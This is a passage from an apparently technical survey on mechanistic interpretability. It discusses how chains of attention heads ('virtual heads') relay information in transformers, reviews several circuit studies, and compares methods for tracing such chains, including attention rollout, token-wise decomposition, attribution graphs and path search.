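
In a second intervention, the researchers measured the effect on the answers by swapping the position information of the two arguments in the values of head 0.5, while keeping the output head's queries unchanged. The output head then tended to attend to the other colour, and accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Shuffling the positions at random had no such systematic effect. Many answers stayed correct because other heads do similar work. The swap changes everything that head 0.5 passes on about position, so it doesn't isolate the route. The chained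 patching does, but it measures attention rather than answers. Together, the two experiments come close to meeting the fourth condition.

Still, an MLP layer lies between heads 0.5 and 1.1. Tang and colleagues left MLP layers out of their analysis because earlier research had found them less relevant to induction. They showed that a symbol's place in the question can be read from the outputs of heads 0.5 and 1.1 and from the output head's keys. This would be possible if the information passed through unchanged or if the MLP layer converted it to a different code that still distinguishes first place from third.

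Rewriting seems more likely on a second route, which forms the output head's query. In the example "B S D = pink blue pink", encoder heads 1.0 and 1.2 bring the positions of "D" and "S" to the first "pink". Decoder head 0.6 then moves this information through its values to the position where the model generates the next token. The model has to detect that "D" comes just after "S", and Tang and colleagues suggest that head 0.6 subtracts one position from the other. But the model's position embeddings are sinusoidal, so the difference between two of them depends on the symbols' locations as well as the distance between them. The MLP layer between the two steps may therefore help with the comparison.

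The researchers found nearly the same circuit in a second model with three encoder layers, three decoder layers and four heads per layer. But the original circuit was brittle. When the function symbol came first, as in "S A B", the model did no better than guessing.

### Tracking boxes and beliefs

Longer relays may exist in language models with billions of parameters. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues gave Llama-7B lists of seven objects in labelled boxes, such as an apple in box F, followed by "Box F contains the". The model answered correctly 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. A circuit of 72 heads matched this accuracy when they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages.

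Path patching revealed four groups of heads. The first collects information at the box's label in the list, the second moves it to the label in the question, and the third moves it to the last token. Both links between these three groups run through values, so the groups form virtual heads of order 3. The third group's output enters the queries of the fourth group, which attends to "apple" and copies it.

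The chain carries the box's position in the list, not the object. Before pruning, the first three groups had 5, 25 and 10 heads, which allow up to 1,250 chains with one head from each group. The researchers tested the links one at a time and kept all MLP layers in the computation, so the MLPs may have rewritten the information at either intermediate token.

Some of the same researchers later studied how models track characters' beliefs. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a different drink, without seeing what the other does. They replaced residual stream vectors in Llama-3-70B-Instruct with vectors from altered stories, using 80 stories for each experiment.

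At the last token, between layers 34 and 52, the vector encoded whether the answer was the first or second drink in the story, but not yet the drink itself. Replacing it with the vector from an altered story made the model name the drink at the newly encoded position in the original story. After layer 56, the vector contained the answer, and the same replacement made the model name the drink from the altered story.

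The model therefore retrieves the drink's place first, then uses it to find the drink. The second step uses the place in a query, so the two steps don't form a virtual head. A virtual head could still contribute earlier, because information about a character's place in the story appears to travel to the character's name in the question and then to the last token. But Prakash and colleagues can't confirm this, because they replaced whole vectors or parts of them, not what individual heads pass to each other.

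### Relays and virtual heads

None of these studies rules out the possibility that MLP layers rewrite the information at the intermediate token, so none fully shows that virtual heads relay the information. The function-composition and box-tracking circuits come closest, since both include known heads that pass information through values. The label words and commas are relays in a broader sense, though the label words may work mainly through keys. For the multiple-choice question, the relay itself is still a hypothesis.

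| Case | A head brings the information | A later head's values carry it on | No MLP rewriting | Intervention on the route alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label words | Yes, heads not identified | Unclear, may be keys | Not shown | No |
| Commas, Pythia-2.8b | Yes, heads not identified | Yes | Not shown | No, changes all values at the commas |
| "movie", GPT-2 small | Yes | Not separated from keys | Not shown | Partly |
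| Multiple choice | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | No |
| Function composition | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Nearly |
| Box tracking | Yes | Yes | Not shown | One link at a time |
| Belief tracking | Probably, heads not identified | Possibly for the character's place; the drink's place enters a query | Not shown | No |

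## How do researchers trace or avoid chains of heads?

A researcher has to find the heads that might form a relay before testing whether it is a virtual head. A deep model has too many chains to check one by one, so most methods either add up all the chains between two points or split them into single steps. A few recent methods search for the chains that matter.

### Multiplying attention patterns

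Attention rollout uses only the attention patterns. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the patterns of all the heads in a layer, mix the result equally with the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiply the layers together. With Ā1 and Ā2 for the averaged patterns of two layers, this gives

(½Id + ½Ā2) · (½Id + ½Ā1) = ¼Id + ¼Ā1 + ¼Ā2 + ¼Ā2·Ā1

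These are the four parts of the path expansion without their OV matrices. The last part is the average pattern of all the virtual heads, so virtual heads get a quarter of the weight in any two-layer model, regardless of what information they move. In a 12-layer model, chains of two or more heads get 99.7% of the weight.

Suppose a model has one head per layer and reads three tokens. Head h1 moves content from token 1 to token 2, and h2 moves content from token 2 to token 3, both with full attention. All other positions attend to themselves. Rollout then gives token 1 a weight of 0.25 at the third position, all of it from the virtual head h2∘h1. Now let token 1 have a 1 in dimension 1 of the stream, which h1 copies to dimension 2 at token 2. What reaches the third position depends on what h2 reads:

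```
h2 reads                       rollout weight    what arrives
                               of token 1        from token 1
dimension 2                        0.25               1
dimension 1                        0.25               0
dimension 2, sign reversed         0.25              −1
```

Rollout doesn't distinguish between these cases. In the last case, the virtual head subtracts what h1 moved, much as the erasing heads in GELU-4L do.

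Rollout can still be a useful approximation. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a sentence needs a singular or plural verb, then measured each input token's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" token. Last-layer attention correlated with these measurements at 0.29, and rollout at 0.71. On a sentiment classifier, they compared both methods with input gradients, and the correlations were only 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout.

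Those models let every position attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warn that under a causal mask, rollout will favour early tokens, which have more routes to the end of the text. If we count routes by the positions they visit, 12 layers allow 12 routes from the previous token and 352,716 from the token ten positions back. According to *RIFT* (2026), having so many routes makes scores that add them all up misleading. Its method scores each token by its single best route.

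When *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model, rollout's mean average precision on a question-answering dataset was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which perturbs attention. Another weakness of rollout is that it averages the heads. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead uses ablations to learn how much each head's attention should count. Rollout remains in use, but *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats its output as a summary of attention, not an exact account of how the hidden states evolve.

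### Keeping a separate vector for each token

*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) keeps the OV matrices. At each position, the method stores a separate vector for every token up to that point, plus one for the accumulated biases. At the start, the only non-zero vector at each position is the embedding of that position's own token. Each head applies its recorded attention pattern and OV matrix to every token's vectors separately. Layer normalisation divides all the stored vectors by the divisor computed from the full stream. At the end, the vectors stored at each position add up exactly to the model's real final vector there.

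In an attention-only model without layer normalisation, the vector for token j at position i is

Σ (A_n···A_1)_ij · W_OVn···W_OV1 x_j

where the sum runs over all chains of every order. For the three-token example, this gives the correct values of 1, 0 and −1. But the method doesn't separate the chains within each sum. If virtual heads erase most of what an early head wrote, only the remainder is visible.

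For MLP layers, Oh and Schuler also replace each neuron's activation function with its tangent line at the neuron's actual input. They multiply each token's share of the input by the line's slope and add the intercept to the bias vector. The sum is still exact, but the shares don't predict what would happen if a token changed. Suppose a neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero receives +1 from one token and −3 from another. Its input is −2, where the slope is zero, so both tokens' shares of the output are zero, even though the neuron would output 1 without the second token.

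Oh and Schuler measure a token's importance by subtracting its share of the logits and seeing how much the log probability of the next word falls. In the 125-million-parameter OPT model, the most influential words were mainly those that often occur with the predicted word, as "wedding" does with "groom". Importance correlated only weakly with average attention weights, and most strongly in the first layer, where heads still read unmixed tokens. The method can't show whether information from "wedding" reached the prediction in one attention step or several.

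### Many chains in one edge

Attribution graphs trace features instead of tokens. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLP layers with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the MLP outputs using features that are rarely active. For a given prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Each contribution is an edge in the graph.

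Suppose that a source feature writes direction v_s at position j, a target feature reads direction v_t at a later position i, and two attention layers lie between them. Leaving out the normalisation divisors, the weight of the edge is

```
w =  Σ A1_ij · v_tᵀ W_OV1 v_s
  +  Σ A2_ij · v_tᵀ W_OV2 v_s
  +  Σ Σ (A2·A1)_ij · v_tᵀ W_OV2 W_OV1 v_s
```

The third line contains the virtual heads. A backward pass through the frozen model computes the total without computing each term separately. The graph stores only this total, multiplied by the source feature's activation. The number of hidden terms grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features.

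In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features at each of the relevant words raise the logit of "DAG" both through intermediate features and through a direct edge. The direct edge from "Digital" includes every individual head and every virtual head that could have carried the information, so we can't tell which did. "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend, an effect these graphs leave out.

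Virtual heads are hidden within the graph's direct edges, but those edges exclude routes through MLP layers, which have to pass through a transcoder feature or an error term. The relay studies in larger models couldn't separate virtual heads from MLP routes. But the graph describes a replacement model, which may work differently from the original, so Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by perturbing features and seeing whether the original model responds as expected.

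### Breaking chains with intermediate features

Kamath and colleagues wanted to know how much each head contributes to an edge. To avoid counting paths, they put features between the attention layers, so that no edge passes through more than one of them. They tried three ways of doing this:

- Multi-token transcoders stand in for an attention layer. Each of their features moves between positions using a weighted combination of the patterns of that layer's heads.
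- Sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer add features there, alongside the transcoder features for the MLPs.
- Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream supply features at every layer, with edges only between adjacent layers.

They chose the third because, with the other two, reconstruction errors built up across the layers until error terms dominated the graphs. In *Progress on Attention*, an earlier and explicitly preliminary update, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had found the second option only moderately useful because the extra features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess.

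With residual-stream features, each edge is the sum of an attention part, an MLP part and a part that the residual stream carries unchanged. The share of a single head is

a_s · a_t · A_ij · v_tᵀ W_OV v_s

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features. For example, if these are 2 and 1, three heads in the same layer might have these shares:

| Head | Attention from i to j | v_tᵀ W_OV v_s | Share of the edge |
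|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Head c attends strongly to the source, but nothing it moves affects the target feature. Attention weights alone would rank it above head b.

A virtual head now appears as two edges that meet at a feature. If h1 and h2 are ten layers apart, the path between them runs through a feature at every layer, and a researcher has to check that the residual stream, rather than an MLP layer, carries the information at each step. The shares can also be hard to combine. Suppose h1 supplies 60% of an intermediate feature's activation and the embedding supplies the rest. Head h2 moves the whole feature, so only about 60% of h2's share belongs to the virtual head. Anything h1 wrote that the autoencoder didn't capture ends up in an error term.

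The MLP layers cause a further problem, because each edge now measures the effect of a very small change in the source feature, and larger changes don't have proportional effects through an MLP layer. The neuron with an input of −2 would contribute nothing to an edge, although a large enough change would activate it. Kamath and colleagues accept that the resulting attributions may be hard to interpret or apply only to the prompt they came from. Transcoders avoid this problem, but they don't show the heads.

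Researchers can also exclude chains from a measurement. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) re-expresses attention layers as a larger set of simpler heads. To test one of these heads, the researchers ablate its output and let the change spread through the residual stream and MLP layers but not through other attention heads. This excludes the effect of every virtual head that starts with the ablated head. The researchers found specialised heads this way, such as one that attends to the previous number in a sequence and predicts the next, but the test can't show whether later heads move their outputs further.

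### Functions spread over several heads

All of this treats a single head as one step in a chain, but a step may involve several heads. If heads in the same layer share an attention pattern A, their outputs add up to

A ⊗ (W_OV1 + W_OV2 + …)

where the matrices now belong to heads in the same layer. The sum has the form of one head, except that its OV matrix can have a higher rank than a single head allows. It would then make more sense to treat the group as one step.

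*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into rank-one pieces. One query piece and one key piece together make several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens, and both pieces matter on nearly every token. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended there strongly. There is weak evidence that these heads read from different directions, so together they may move more information about the previous token than any one of them could. A chain that includes only the strongest previous-token head would leave out the other heads' contributions.

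Jermyn and colleagues have broader but preliminary evidence from an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature of a multi-token transcoder to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also attended between seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together. It needed about half as many active features as separate autoencoders for the two layers. They take this as evidence that some functions are spread across layers, but both layers read the same residual stream, so their values would probably overlap even if their heads had unrelated functions.

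Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, also suspect that some functions are spread across heads but say they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and clear only when several are viewed together. The previous-token heads probably wouldn't qualify, because attention to recent tokens is already visible in each of them.

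A single head can also have several functions. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from the last three digits of a year to the first digit, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from a line break to an earlier one. A virtual head that includes this head could therefore do different things in different texts.

### Searching for important chains

Kamath and colleagues suggest that a search algorithm might find the important paths within an edge. *Every Component Is a Lookup* describes a similar search that starts from a logit instead of an edge. The search divides credit for the logit among the heads and MLP layers. For each head, it splits the credit among the source positions, and then among the earlier components that supplied the queries, keys and values. It continues back to the embeddings. Because each step through a head is labelled as query,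 key or value, a researcher can recognise a virtual head as one head feeding directly into the values of another.

The search gives queries, keys and values equal weight, so a step through values gets at most a third of a head's credit, apart from a limited increase when positive and negative contributions cancel. Without that increase, a route that starts with a credit of 1 and passes through the values of seven heads ends with less than 0.0005. The search drops anything below 0.001, so it tends to lose long chains even if they matter. Chen, Plaat and van Stein report that their results were stable under other settings, but acknowledge that the search can miss weak routes in deeper models.

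They also tested whether their scores for connections between components predict the effect of ablation. For connections to attention heads, the rank correlations within layers averaged 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the model. But these scores measure only the effect on keys, so the test doesn't validate the method's estimates of V-composition.

*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) searches by intervention instead, in a model that produces two-digit answers. The search works backwards from the answer. It blocks attention from one position to another in the first few layers, then in progressively more layers, and measures how many answers become wrong. The researchers then test the links they kept by blocking the others. This method finds the positions that information passes through, but it can't identify virtual heads because it blocks every head at once and blocks keys and values together.

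*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) avoids listing paths altogether. To find a head's share of an edge, the researchers compute the total over all paths and subtract the total over the paths that avoid the head. Suppose h1 contributes 0.3 to an edge by itself, h2 contributes 0.5, and their virtual head contributes 0.2:

```
all paths                 1.0
paths that avoid h1       0.5    →  share of h1 = 0.5
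paths that avoid h2       0.3    →  share of h2 = 0.7
```

The shares add up to 1.2 because each includes the virtual head. The same calculation could isolate the virtual head by subtracting from the total the paths that avoid h1 and those that avoid h2, then adding back the paths that avoid both, which contribute nothing here: 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.2. In a deeper model, this would give the combined contribution of all chains that contain both heads. Each pair requires only four totals, but checking all 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 small would still be a lot of work for one edge.

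Further training can reduce the number of candidates. The same paper trains GPT-2 to use sparser attention and compares it with the original on ten attribution graphs. In the sparse model, 3.4 times fewer heads on average accounted for 90% of the attribution. If the heads are spread over the layers in the same way, there are roughly 12 times fewer pairs to check. But the virtual heads in the retrained model may differ from those in the original.
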